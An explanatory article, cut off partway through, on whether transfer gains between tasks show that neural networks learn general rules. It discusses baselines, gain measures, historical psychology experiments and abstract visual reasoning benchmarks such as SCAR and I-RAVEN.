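# Transfer gains between reasoning tasks as evidence that neural networks learn general rules

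## What a transfer gain is and what it could mean

In machine learning, transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Here the learners are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights usually start at random values, so the network can do nothing useful at first. Its later abilities come from the examples and from how its designers arranged its layers.

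A network often scores higher on a task if it has also trained on related ones, and this improvement is called a transfer gain. A network that had found a general rule, one that holds beyond the examples it came from, ought to improve in this way. Other mechanisms also raise the score, and some of them work even when the related tasks contain no rule. A transfer gain is therefore weaker evidence of a general rule than people who study machine reasoning tend to assume.

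### Joint training, transfer and the baseline

In joint training, also called multi-task learning, one network trains on several tasks together. In transfer, the network trains on one or more source tasks and is then trained further, or only tested, on a different target task. Researchers usually compare the resulting target-task score with a single-task baseline, the score of a model trained only on the target task. The transfer gain is the score after joint training or transfer minus that baseline. A negative gain means the other tasks made the model worse at the target, which is called negative transfer.

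Much of the thinking about joint training goes back to *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997). The networks in that paper were small, with a row of inputs and one hidden layer of units that compute intermediate features. A single-task network had one output, while a multitask network had the same inputs but one output per task, all computed from the same hidden layer. Since the errors on all the tasks adjust that layer, a feature that forms there for one task is available to the rest.

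One experiment used simulated road images, each reduced to a single line of 32 pixels. The main task was to predict the steering direction. The eight extra tasks included predicting the position of the road's left edge, the number of lanes and the brightness of the surface. The single-task and multitask networks trained on the same images, but the multitask network was given nine correct answers per image instead of one. The root-mean-square steering error fell from 0.069 for the best single-task network to 0.058 for the multitask network.

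In another experiment, a robot had to predict what its sonar and camera would register 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres further on. Joint training cut the error by 10.9 per cent at 8 metres and by 9.7 per cent at 4 metres, but raised it by 2.7 per cent at 1 metre. The rise was not statistically significant, but Caruana suspected that joint training helps hard tasks partly at the expense of easy ones, because the easy ones have more to lose. An average over all the tasks would hide such a loss.

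### Four measures that can disagree

Write s for the target score after joint training or transfer and b for the single-task baseline, both in per cent correct. The two commonest measures are

gain in points = s − b

share of errors removed = (s − b) / (100 − b)

In an invented example, a model's score rises from 60% to 70% on task A and from 90% to 95% on task B. Task A gained twice as many points, but its error rate fell by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, while task B's fell by half, from 10% to 5%. Which task improved more depends on the measure, so the choice to report only one measure affects which task appears to have improved more.

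The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) met the same problem in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, where they timed people marking certain words on printed pages. They thought that going from 96 to 98 per cent of the words was more than a 2 per cent improvement, because accuracy is harder to gain near the top, but that going from four omissions to two was less than a 50 per cent improvement. So they kept both measures, which still seems sensible.

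A third measure concerns speed. Let n_b(q) be the number of training steps (or training examples) that the baseline model needs to reach some score q, and n_s(q) the number that the model with the other training needs on the target task. Then

share of training saved = 1 − n_s(q) / n_b(q)

If the baseline takes 10,000 steps to reach 80 per cent and the other model takes 4,000, the saving is 60 per cent. The gain in points is still zero if both models finish at the same score. Because the saving depends on the choice of q, some researchers instead average accuracy over all of training. The formula also leaves out the steps used to train on the source task.

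The last measure suits models that arrive with broad earlier training, called pretraining, as language models do. Here the reference point is the starting model's own score, b₀. Let d be its score after further training on the target domain itself, and s its score after further training on something else. Then

share of the in-domain gain recovered = (s − b₀) / (d − b₀)

Suppose a model scores 40 per cent in mathematics before training, 60 after training on mathematics, and 50 after training on puzzles instead. Training on puzzles recovers half of the in-domain gain. If the mathematics-trained model is the single-task baseline, the same result is a transfer gain of −10 points. Both descriptions are correct, but they leave very different impressions. The share recovered is also unstable when the in-domain gain is small. If training on mathematics adds only two points, one point of noise in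 the score after puzzle training changes the share by 50 percentage points.

### What a fair baseline must match

A weak baseline inflates a gain as effectively as a strong result does, so the two models should differ only in the extra tasks.

The baseline model needs as many target-task examples as the transfer network got. Caruana's road experiment did this most cleanly, using identical images for both networks. Training steps are harder to match, because a network that trains on a source task and then on the target has had more weight updates in total. If the baseline stops early, some of the gain comes from that extra training. The baseline therefore needs to get as many steps in total or train until it stops improving.

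Tuning is probably the largest unnoticed source of distortion in these comparisons. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared pretrained image networks with networks that started from random weights. The pretrained networks generally did better with a small learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, and the others did better with a large one. On chest X-rays, the pretrained network failed to train at all at the larger rate. A single shared learning rate would therefore have favoured one group or the other. They also gave the randomly initialised networks 400 passes through the X-ray images and the pretrained ones 200, so that both had time to converge.

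Model size matters because tasks that share a network compete for its units, which leaves each task with a smaller effective network, and a smaller network sometimes generalises better. Caruana therefore ran the single-task steering network at four sizes, reported the gain over the best of them, and left the joint network's size untuned. The four single-task sizes gave steering errors from 0.069 to 0.093, a spread more than twice as wide as the joint network's gain over the best one. The joint network's advantage in steering is 15.9 per cent over the best size and 27.7 per cent over the average of the four. Finally, results vary with the random starting weights, so each side needs several runs with different random seeds, and Caruana used ten.

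A study that finds no transfer should include a check that the first task was learned. *Rethinking transfer: A simple proposal with multiple implications*, a review of research on human learning, attributes a number of reported failures to people not having learned the first task properly, and gives several examples. A network that scores poorly on the first task likewise has little to transfer.

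### Four explanations of a gain

Caruana saw that even when a gain survives a fair baseline, the extra outputs might be helping for uninteresting reasons. They could add noise, which sometimes improves generalisation, raise the effective learning rate of the first layer, or use up spare capacity. To test for such effects, Caruana shuffled the extra tasks' answers among the training examples, which kept the answers' overall distribution but removed their relation to the images. In every domain the advantage disappeared, and the joint networks fell back to about the single-task level. Shuffled tasks still use up capacity, so the test could not settle whether that explained the gain, but joint networks also kept their advantage when they were larger than all the single-task networks combined.

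The shuffle test shows that the content of the extra tasks matters, but not what kind of content matters. The position of the road's edge is nearly an input to the steering direction, and the mechanisms Caruana describes mostly depend on a particular hidden feature that both tasks need. For instance, if the training answers are noisy, two tasks that depend on the same feature give the network two noisy signals about it, which it can average.

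Another of Caruana's experiments is more suggestive. One network learned 120 functions of the form "if one variable exceeds ½, output a second variable, otherwise a third", with the variables drawn from a set of six. The more variables two functions had in common, the more they relied on the same hidden units. Functions with no variables in common relied on slightly different hidden units, even though they had the same if-then-else form. So the functions shared hidden units according to their variables, not their form. But the network had a single hidden layer, which gave it no obvious way to apply one form to different inputs, so the finding may not hold for other designs.

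There are at least four things that a gain could come from.

*Task overlap* is what two tasks share in their concrete inputs, features, intermediate steps or answer format. For example, a network that has learned to find the road's edge has already learned part of the steering task. If overlap explains a transfer gain, the gain should grow with the amount of overlap and disappear when the target task uses new symbols or a new format.

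A transfer gain could come from *better low-level features or easier optimisation*, meaning that training on the source task improved how the network handles raw input or gave it a better starting point for further training. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that image networks trained on quite different pictures develop much the same first layer, which detects edges and blobs of colour, while later layers become specific to their task. They also found that transferred layers could leave an improvement that lasted through further training on the target. If this explanation is right, source tasks with no logical relation to the target should also help, provided that the inputs look alike, and much of the gain should be faster learning.

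*Earlier knowledge* can explain a transfer gain only in a pretrained model. The further training may teach nothing new about the target task and merely make the model use what it already had, for example by getting it to reason at greater length or to put its answer where the grading program looks for it. If so, a network that starts from random weights should gain nothing, and many unrelated source tasks should give similar gains. Language models have reportedly improved at mathematics even after training with random rewards. One can also look for the ability before the further training by measuring the starting model's pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If pass@k is already high, the knowledge was probably there.

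A *general rule* is a regularity that the model can apply to new symbols, objects or tasks that follow the same rule but differ on the surface. Learning it should help on held-out tasks, which are tasks from the same family that the model never saw in training. Training on a contrast task, which keeps the surface of the source but breaks the rule it shares with the target, should not help on the target.

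Four changes to an experiment pull these accounts apart:

| Source of the gain | Contrast task as the source | Same rule, new symbols | Source with no rule in it | Network without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task overlap | gain mostly stays | gain goes | gain shrinks or goes | gain stays |
| Low-level features, easier optimisation | gain stays | gain stays if the inputs still look alike | gain stays | gain stays |
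| Earlier knowledge | gain stays | gain stays | gain may stay | gain goes |
| General rule | gain goes | gain stays | gain goes | gain stays |

The table's entries are approximate. If the overlap lies in an intermediate step, a contrast task may remove that step along with the rule, and the result will look like evidence for the rule. Caruana's shuffling has this problem because it destroyed both the shared features and any shared rule. More than one explanation can also be true at once. Seven points of a ten-point gain might come from overlap and three from a rule, so the useful quantity is how much larger the gain is with the real source task than with the contrast task. Measuring this requires three training conditions: the target task alone, the real source task followed by the target, and the contrast task followed by the target.

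### The same dispute in 1901 and 1908

Psychologists argued over whether practice improves general abilities long before anyone trained a neural network. Many teachers believed that studying Latin or mathematics strengthened reasoning in general, but Thorndike and Woodworth doubted it. In their experiment, five people practised marking every word that contained both e and s until they became much better at it. Before and after this practice, they took tests with other pairs of letters, with misspelled words, and with the letter A among 500 capitals.

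The skill did not carry over in full to any of these. On pages like the practice pages, accuracy improved most clearly for the pairs s–p and e–r, each of which contains one of the practised letters. On pages with a different layout, performance worsened for all three pairs, but least for e–r. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads through "identical elements", things that the two activities literally have in common, such as looking for an s or moving the eyes across a column of a certain width.

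As a rough baseline, Thorndike and Woodworth had eight people take three of the tests twice with no practice in between. These people needed 95, 91 and 86 per cent of their original time on the second attempt, so some of the trained group's speed-up came from familiarity with the test. Practice could also make people faster but less accurate. After one person practised marking words with c and t for 27 minutes, their time on other letter combinations fell from 655 to 482 seconds, but their errors rose from 12 to 28. Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that they had no way to weigh time saved against accuracy lost.

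The best-known reply came from another psychologist, Charles Judd, in 1908. Children threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not where it appears to be, and Judd explained this principle to half of the children. The two groups did equally well in the practice task. When Judd then changed the depth of the water, the children who knew the principle did a lot better, according to Glessmer (2016). The others had presumably learned how far to aim from the apparent target, a correction that fits only one depth.

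Identical elements correspond closely to task overlap, and Judd's principle to a general rule. In the water experiment, the two groups performed similarly at the practised depth and differed only when the depth changed, which is the most useful lesson for testing networks. But Judd told one group the rule, so the experiment is evidence that a learner given a principle can apply it to a new case. The claim about networks requires that practice alone can produce the principle, and the experiment is much weaker evidence for that.

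The two theories also began to overlap. By 1903 Thorndike counted ideas of method and general principles among the identical elements, which makes it hard to think of a result that would refute his theory. The dispute was still unresolved a century later. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blamed the lack of progress on researchers comparing unlike cases. They listed nine dimensions along which the learning situation and the test can differ, and argued that a single overall figure for far transfer (transfer to quite different situations) makes no sense. The same seems true of networks, so asking whether a network's learning transfers is not much use until someone has specified what changed between training and test and what stayed the same.

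### Gains without a rule

Two image experiments from 2020 show that a network can gain from pretraining without learning a general rule. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) pretrained networks on photographs with randomly drawn labels. One ship might be labelled "frog" and the next something else. The labels had no connection to the pictures, so the networks could only memorise them. The paper then replaced the output layer and trained the networks on different photographs, in some runs with the correct labels.

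They also removed one trivial advantage. Pretraining tends to enlarge the weights, which acts like a change of learning rate, so they shrank each layer back to its original overall size before the second stage. In a small network with three layers of image filters, the pretrained version was still ahead of one that started from scratch. These are its accuracies on the correctly labelled pictures, in per cent:

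| | From scratch | After random-label pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Test pictures, 100 steps | 31 | 39 |
| Test pictures, 1,000 steps | 53 | 57 |
| Training pictures, 1,000 steps | 58 | 78 |

The large difference is on the training pictures. On new pictures, the gain was eight points early on and four points later. In a separate experiment with a larger network, the pretrained version trained on the correct labels in fewer steps but finished with lower test accuracy than the version trained from scratch, which is negative transfer.

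Small patches of photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions of greatest variation are called principal components. Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels aligns the first-layer filters with the principal components of the input, assuming normally distributed data and starting weights that favour no direction. The proof relies on symmetry. Random labels also favour no direction, so the weights can only align with the directions of the data.

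They then tested whether this alignment explains the benefit. They computed filters for the three layers from the principal components of the photographs, without any pretraining. With these filters, the network reached 40 per cent on test pictures after 100 steps and 56 per cent after 1,000, almost the same as the pretrained network. Filters built from the components with the *least* variation did worse than random ones, reaching 15 and 44 per cent. This is very strong evidence that the small network's gain came from the statistics of image patches.

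With other settings for the starting weights and the number of random classes, pretraining slowed the second stage down. Units in the later layers had become so specialised that many of them stopped responding when the task changed, though a wider network reduced the problem. In one of two sets of runs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, only one type of network gained. It was the one type whose weights the researchers had not shrunk back, so the trivial explanation could still account for that gain. They also compared networks at identical settings, so tuning the baseline separately might close some of the gap.

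Neyshabur and colleagues instead damaged the target task. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on four kinds of picture: photographs of everyday objects, clipart, quick line drawings, and chest X-rays. When the tasks were undamaged, pretraining helped on all four. On clipart, accuracy was 74.32 per cent with pretraining and 57.91 per cent from scratch, a gain of 16.4 points that removes 39 per cent of the errors. They preferred to express the gain as a share of the pretrained network's accuracy, which gives 22 per cent.

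Next they cut the target pictures into square blocks and shuffled them, using smaller and smaller blocks down to single pixels. Shuffling single pixels destroys every edge, shape and texture and leaves only the collection of pixel values. Accuracy fell for both the pretrained network and the one trained from scratch. The pretrained network's relative advantage in accuracy also shrank on photographs and clipart, as expected if it had been reusing visual features, but not on line drawings. Its speed advantage hardly depended on those features. As the blocks got smaller, it kept fitting its training pictures about as quickly as before, while the network trained from scratch slowed down drastically.

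Neyshabur and colleagues also started training on the target task from snapshots saved at different points in pretraining. The gain in learning speed levelled off with snapshots from about the tenth pass through ImageNet, but the gain in final accuracy on photographs and clipart kept growing until about the sixtieth. A study that measures only how quickly a network learns the target task could therefore capture the part of the benefit that depends least on the content of the source task.

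There is still evidence of feature reuse. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) compared networks before and after training on medical pictures and found that many layers still computed similar features. The weights also stayed close to their pretrained values, especially where the gains were largest. The paper interprets this as a sign of reuse, which is plausible, but the weights might also have changed little because pretraining had left them at a convenient starting point, whatever features they encoded. Scrambled pictures are a better way to separate these explanations, because they remove the features but keep the same starting point.

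## One network for several kinds of picture puzzle

Picture puzzles from intelligence tests are better suited to studying rule learning than photographs, which follow no explicit rule, because the program that generates each puzzle starts with a rule and draws shapes that obey it. In *One Self-Configurable Model to Solve Many Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2023) built SCAR, a network that accepts three kinds of puzzle. It often solved one kind better after training on others, which they interpret as knowledge reuse. Some of the gains are probably real, but the largest occurred in networks with weak baseline performance, and the experiments could not separate the effect of reusing a rule from that of reusing experience with similar pictures.

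### The puzzles

A Raven's matrix is a 3×3 grid of panels with the bottom-right one missing. The solver picks the missing panel from up to eight candidates. In a simple example, the number of shapes goes up by one along each row.

A visual analogy has two rows of three panels. The top row shows a relation, such as a steady increase in the number of shapes, and the solver has to complete the bottom row so that the same relation holds for something else, such as the colour of the lines. An odd-one-out puzzle is a single row of four to six panels. All but one share a feature, such as size, and the solver has to find the exception.

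SCAR trained on five datasets, three of them made of Raven's matrices:

| Dataset | Kind of puzzle | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Rule labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-set | Raven | 660 | 220 | no |
| PGM-S | Raven | 42,000 | 200,000 | yes |
| I-RAVEN | Raven | 42,000 | 14,000 | yes |
| VAP-S | analogy | 42,000 | 100,000 | yes |
| O3 | odd one out | 600 | 200 | no |

PGM-S and VAP-S were sampled from much larger collections so that they would not dominate the small datasets in joint training. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) generated the original PGM puzzles from triples of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. The triple "progression, shape, colour" means that the shapes' grey level rises steadily along the rows or columns. The other relations are the logical operations AND, OR and XOR, and "consistent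 union", where the three panels take their values from one common set, such as a set of shape types. A puzzle combines up to four triples, and features that follow no rule may vary at random as a distraction.

### One grid of weights for three layouts

Most networks for these puzzles turn each panel into a list of numbers, join the lists for a completed puzzle end to end, and multiply the result by a matrix of weights. A Raven's matrix has nine panels and an analogy has six, so a weight matrix sized for one doesn't fit the other. Most models in the field are therefore task-specific, built for one layout.

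SCAR begins the same way, with a small image network that turns each panel into 80 numbers. It then makes a completed grid for each candidate answer by putting that candidate into the gap. A "structure-aware layer" converts each completed grid into a vector of fixed length, further layers convert the vector into a score, and SCAR picks the candidate with the highest score. For odd-one-out puzzles, SCAR leaves out each panel in turn, scores the remaining panels as a group, and picks the panel whose removal gives the highest score.

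The structure-aware layer stores its weights in a grid of 6 rows and 60 columns, where each cell holds a block of weights that can act on one panel. Six is the least common multiple of the possible numbers of rows (1, 2 and 3), and 60 is that of the possible numbers of columns (3 to 6). For a puzzle with r rows and c columns, the layer cuts the stored grid into windows of r by c cells and averages the windows cell by cell. Write W* for the stored grid and W for the weights that act on the panel in row j and column l, counting from zero. Then

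W[j, l] = (1 / (d_r · d_c)) · Σ_i Σ_k W*[i·r + j, k·c + l], with d_r = 6/r and d_c = 60/c

where i runs over the d_r windows down the grid and k over the d_c windows across it. A Raven's matrix uses 2 × 20 = 40 windows, an analogy 3 × 20 = 60, and a row of five panels 6 × 12 = 72.

The layer therefore shares weights by position. Raven's matrices and analogies both have three columns, so their left-hand panels use the same stored columns. Each row of a Raven's matrix uses two stored rows, one of which is also used for the top row of an analogy and the other for the bottom row. Training on one layout changes the weights for the others, even if the puzzles have no rule in common. This could help or hurt performance on the other layouts.

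SCAR needs this layer to solve the puzzles well. For example, replacing it with either of two standard alternatives lowered scores on G-set and odd one out by 17 to 46 points. But Małkiński and Mańdziuk made that comparison only for single-task training, so it doesn't show how the layer affects transfer.

### What the other puzzles added

For joint training, each batch of puzzles came from one randomly chosen dataset, and a separate copy of SCAR then trained further on each dataset. For transfer, the new kind of puzzle was either odd one out or, after the Raven sets alone, the analogies. Training stopped when the score on a separate validation set had not improved for 17 passes through the data, which is a reasonable way to avoid cutting the baseline short. These are SCAR's test scores in per cent:

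| Target | Single-task baseline | With the three Raven sets | With the Raven sets and analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-set | 82.1 | 91.0 | 93.2 |
| PGM-S | 46.1 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 94.7 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| VAP-S | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| O3 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.0 |

The 8.9-point gain on G-set from the Raven sets alone halves the error rate. The gains of 7.6 points on PGM-S and 1.9 points on odd one out each remove about 14 per cent of the errors. On I-RAVEN, the Raven sets made SCAR slightly worse.

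There is a decent case that the network is reusing what it learned on other puzzles. G-set has only 660 training puzzles and PGM-S is hard, so a network trained on either alone has the most to gain from the other puzzles. On I-RAVEN and the analogies, the baseline is already above 90 per cent, and 42,000 training puzzles seem to be enough. Adding analogies, which have a different layout, raised the G-set score by another 2.2 points.

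In a follow-up, *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024) found the same pattern with better statistics. They drew up to 12 lines on top of I-RAVEN puzzles and compared networks pretrained on plain I-RAVEN with networks trained from scratch, using three random seeds. Pretraining added 34.8 points to the score of a network called SCL when it was trained on 1/64 of the new training puzzles, about 660, and 5.9 points when it was trained on all 42,000.

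However, most explanations of a gain predict that it will be largest when target data are scarce. A network that has learned to recognize shapes well on other puzzles needs fewer target puzzles, even if it learned no rule. The line patterns are also overlaid on complete I-RAVEN puzzles, so the source task is part of the target task. Gains concentrated on small datasets suggest that something carried over, but they don't show what it was.

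### How much of a gain could be luck

A test set of 200 puzzles gives a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose that the baseline model gets a fraction b of n test puzzles right, and the other model a fraction s. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the gain is

standard error = √( b(1 − b)/n + s(1 − s)/n )

For odd one out, with n = 200, this gives

√( 0.867 × 0.133/200 + 0.886 × 0.114/200 ) ≈ 0.033

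or 3.3 points. The gain of 1.9 points amounts to about four puzzles and is a little over half a standard error. An approximate 95 per cent interval runs from −4.5 to +8.3 points, so the result is compatible with no transfer at all, and also with quite a lot of it.

G-set has 220 test puzzles, which gives a standard error of about 3.2 points. The gain of 8.9 points is about 20 puzzles, or 2.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.6 to 15.2 points. There was probably a gain on G-set, but its size is very uncertain. PGM-S has 200,000 test puzzles and a standard error of 0.16 points, so the choice of test puzzles can't explain its gain of 7.6 points.

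The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty in SCAR's gain, because both versions of the network presumably took the same test. The standard error then depends on how many puzzles only one version solved. If the pretrained version alone solved 12 of the 200 odd-one-out puzzles and the baseline alone solved 8, the gain would be 2 points, still less than its standard error of about 2.2.

The calculation also leaves out the variation between random seeds, and the SCAR paper reports neither seeds nor error bars. No whole number of correct answers out of 200 gives exactly 86.7 per cent, so the scores may be averages over runs or batches, but there is no way to tell. In the follow-up with three seeds, the standard deviation on I-RAVEN was 2.5 points for SCL and 18.5 for a network called STSN. Seeds alone could easily produce a gain of several points between two runs, at least in the less stable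 networks.

### Weak baselines

Małkiński and Mańdziuk also tested other networks on the odd-one-out task. WReN compares panels in pairs, and the RNN reads them one after another. They adapted SCL, a model designed specifically for Raven's matrices, to other layouts either by giving it SCAR's structure-aware layer (SCL+SAL) or by using only as much of its weight matrix as the puzzle needed.

| Network | Single-task baseline | After the Raven sets | After the Raven sets and analogies | Final gain |
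|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 51.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 | +4.1 |
| SCL+SAL | 63.1 | 65.4 | 75.5 | +12.4 |
| WReN | 65.6 | 65.4 | 65.5 | −0.1 |
| SCL with cropped weights | 66.2 | 79.6 | 81.3 | +15.1 |
| SCAR | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.0 | +2.3 |

By gain, SCL+SAL is one of the best networks here at reusing what it learned. But even after training on some 126,000 other puzzles, it scored 11 points less than SCAR did when trained only on 600 odd-one-out puzzles. SCAR without transfer is therefore the better choice for simply solving the puzzles. SCL+SAL's 12.4-point gain is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, but it mostly reflects how badly the network did without transfer. A weak baseline leaves room for a gain but doesn't guarantee one, as WReN shows.

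The results on the Raven sets fit less well with the idea that reuse depends on a universal architecture. Plain SCL accepts only 3×3 grids, yet it gained more than SCAR from the same joint training. Its score on PGM-S rose from 51.1 to 69.6, a gain of 18.5 points against SCAR's 7.6, and its score on G-set rose from 83.4 to 96.2. SCL+SAL began at almost the same PGM-S score as SCL, 51.5, but reached only 58.1. In this comparison, the SAL layer, which was meant to help networks share knowledge, reduced the gain by about two thirds. Adding analogies to the training raised SCL+SAL's score to 68.6, close to what SCL had reached without them. The layer's advantage is therefore that it lets the network train on other layouts.

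Joint training also hurt some networks. The RNN lost 4.9 points on I-RAVEN after training on the Raven sets, and 11.1 points when the training included analogies. RelBase, another task-specific model, gained 13.7 points on PGM-S and lost 4.4 on I-RAVEN.

A baseline can be weak because of the training settings rather than the network. SCL scored 95.5 per cent on I-RAVEN in the SCAR experiments but 83.4 in the follow-up, which used no data augmentation (random flips and rotations of the training pictures) and changed some other settings. That 12.1-point difference is larger than any gain SCAR made. The most extreme case is STSN, which improved by 62.2 points on G-set after joint training, from 24.5 to 86.7 per cent. But G-set has up to five candidate answers, so 24.5 per cent is close to guessing. On I-RAVEN, STSN's baseline was 52.6 per cent, although its designers had reported 95.7. Małkiński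 and Mańdziuk suggest that differences in training settings might explain the shortfall.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024) give an even clearer example in *A Unified View of Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems*. They drew each puzzle as one picture, so that ordinary image networks could process it without being given the positions of the panels, and pretrained the networks on the full PGM dataset of 1.2 million training puzzles. Pretraining raised the score of a network called ViP-Nano on G-set from 20.0 to 95.0 per cent. But 20.0 per cent is exactly the score for guessing among five answers, so without pretraining the network had failed to train at all. Networks that had trained properly without it, such as MaxViT-Pico at 95.6 per cent, gained nothing.

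On I-RAVEN with eight candidate answers, every network trained from scratch scored at or near the guessing level of 12.5 per cent. Pretraining on PGM raised the score of UMAVR, a network designed for this format, from 13.1 to 42.8 per cent. UMAVR reached 86.9 per cent without any other dataset when it trained on I-RAVEN puzzles with two candidate answers, then three, and so on up to eight. The original baseline had apparently failed because the network could not start learning on the full problem. Much of the gain from PGM may therefore have come from easier optimisation rather than from reuse of something learned on PGM.

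Pretraining on one kind of puzzle could also make a network much worse at another. With two candidate answers on I-RAVEN, pretraining on PGM lowered TinyViT-5M's accuracy from 83.5 to 56.9 per cent.

### What the puzzles had in common

Even if we set aside the noise and weak baselines and accept that SCAR gained about nine points on G-set and eight on PGM-S, it is very hard to tell whether the network reused a general rule, because the datasets overlap in so many ways.

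An earlier survey, *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022), noted that the odd-one-out puzzles use pictures analogous to those in G-set, and recommended them for transfer experiments partly for that reason. This makes sense if the aim is to find transfer, but a network that has learned to recognise the size, colour and rotation of the shapes in G-set should do better on odd-one-out puzzles even if it has learned nothing about rules.

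PGM and the analogies share both pictures and rules. Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) built the analogies in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* from progression, AND, OR and XOR, all of which also occur in PGM. They applied these rules to the types and colours of lines and to the type, colour, size, number and position of shapes, which are close to PGM's attributes. The further 10.5 points that SCL+SAL gained on PGM-S from the analogies could therefore have come from the rules, the pictures or both.

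High scores on the analogies are also weaker evidence of analogical reasoning than they seem. Hill and colleagues trained a network on only the bottom row and the candidate answers, leaving out the top row, which shows the relation to be matched. The network still reached 97 per cent accuracy after long training when the wrong answers were random values of the right attribute. It reached only 32 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, when each wrong answer completed the bottom row with a different relation. The dataset contains both kinds of wrong answer.

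The rules in the PGM-S test were not new either. PGM-S comes from Barrett and colleagues' Neutral regime, where any triple of relation, object and attribute can occur in both training and test puzzles, and only the pictures differ. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) describes it as the easiest of PGM's eight regimes. The other seven withhold something from training, for example particular triples or all rules about the colour of shapes. A network can do well in the Neutral regime by learning each triple separately, without learning a general rule of progression that covers both colour and size.

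SCAR was also taught the rules fairly directly. On PGM-S, I-RAVEN and the analogies, it had to predict which rules each puzzle followed as well as the answer, and errors on the rules counted ten times as much as errors on the answer. Barrett and colleagues had found that this kind of training makes networks generalise markedly better. G-set and the odd-one-out puzzles have no rule labels, so their single-task baselines never received any, whereas the networks pretrained on the Raven sets had seen 84,000 labelled puzzles. Some of the gain may come from these labels, which played the same part as Judd's explanation in the dart experiment.

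The joint-training scores come from the specialised copies, not from one network that solves everything. The experiment shows that joint training is a good starting point, but it doesn't show whether one set of weights could hold all the skills at once.

The largest omission is a source task without logical rules. In a different setting, Maennel and colleagues got gains about as large as SCAR's from random labels, so a gain of this size doesn't require a rule. The single-picture study comes closest to testing an unrelated source. In it, seven large image networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They beat guessing only on I-RAVEN with two candidate answers, where two of them reached 75.6 and 83.6 per cent. Photographs therefore helped in only a few cases, which is mild evidence that puzzle training supplies something more specific than good edge detectors, though not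 necessarily a rule. A better comparison would use PGM puzzles with the same shapes and layout, but with the "correct" answer chosen at random. If SCAR gained nearly as much from those, the rules would have contributed little.

### Known rules on unfamiliar attributes

The follow-up to SCAR contains a more direct test of whether networks learn rules in a general form. In A-I-RAVEN, one attribute stays constant along the rows in every training puzzle, while the other attributes follow the full range of rules. In the test puzzles, that attribute follows one of the other rules instead. For example, a network might see progression in size and colour in training, then be tested on progression in shape type. If it had learned progression as a general rule, the test puzzles should not be much harder.

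It was a lot harder. SCL, which scored 83.4 per cent on ordinary I-RAVEN with these training settings, scored as follows when the test used new rules on the attribute named:

| Attribute with new rules at test | SCL's score |
|---|---|
| Position | 76.7 |
| Size | 65.6 |
| Colour | 65.1 |
| Type of shape | 49.5 |
| Colour and size | 40.8 |
| Size and type | 33.5 |
| Colour and type | 32.0 |

The score for position is inflated, because in four of the seven layouts each part of the panel contains a single object that cannot move, so the new rules change nothing there. All the scores are well above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. The network may have partly generalised the rule, but the puzzle's other attributes still follow familiar rules, which may be enough to eliminate some of the wrong answers. SCL had the best average of 13 networks over all ten versions of this test, and the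 others showed similar drops.

These networks trained on only one dataset, so the results don't directly measure the effect of joint training. But they make it less likely that joint training on the Neutral regime and I-RAVEN would teach a network of this family a concept of progression that it can apply anywhere. It seems more plausible that the network would learn many rules tied to particular attributes, with some sharing between them.

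### Mixed gains in videos and diagrams

An older experiment helps explain why some tasks gain from joint training and others don't. In *Transfer Learning in Visual and Relational Reasoning*, Jayram, Marois and colleagues (2019) trained a network with an external memory on COG, a dataset of short videos with questions about them. They sorted the questions into five groups and compared training on one group with training on several related groups that included it.

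Accuracy on questions that compare objects rose from 58.6 to 92.3 per cent when the network also trained on simpler questions about objects and their attributes. Accuracy on "cognitive" questions, which refer back to the last object of some kind, rose from 68.8 to 97.1 per cent with additional training on questions about location. But accuracy on location questions and on simple questions about attributes fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points. For these groups, a network trained on the group alone had already matched one trained on everything.

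The simpler questions probably help with comparison by teaching the network to find each object, which it must do before it can compare two. Transfer through a shared step like this is useful to know about when designing training data, but it differs from learning an abstract idea of comparison. On the cognitive questions, however, the network did 1.4 points better after training on that family than after training on all the questions. Jayram and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the capacity to master everything at once.

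They also left a question group out of training altogether, using CLEVR, a dataset of still images with questions. Accuracy dropped to zero on counting questions and on questions asking for an attribute, because the remaining groups have only "yes" and "no" as answers and the network had never had to produce a digit or the name of a colour. This sort of failure isn't evidence against a general rule, since a missing answer format can hide any reasoning the network might have been able to transfer.

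A recent study with much larger models also had mixed results. In *Structured and Abstractive Reasoning on Multi-modal Relational Knowledge Images*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated diagrams in which arrows between labelled pictures of people, places and things show how they are related. The eight tasks include counting elements of the diagram, describing it, finding a factual error and filling in a missing item. The researchers further trained pretrained models that accept both pictures and text, either on one task at a time or on all eight together.

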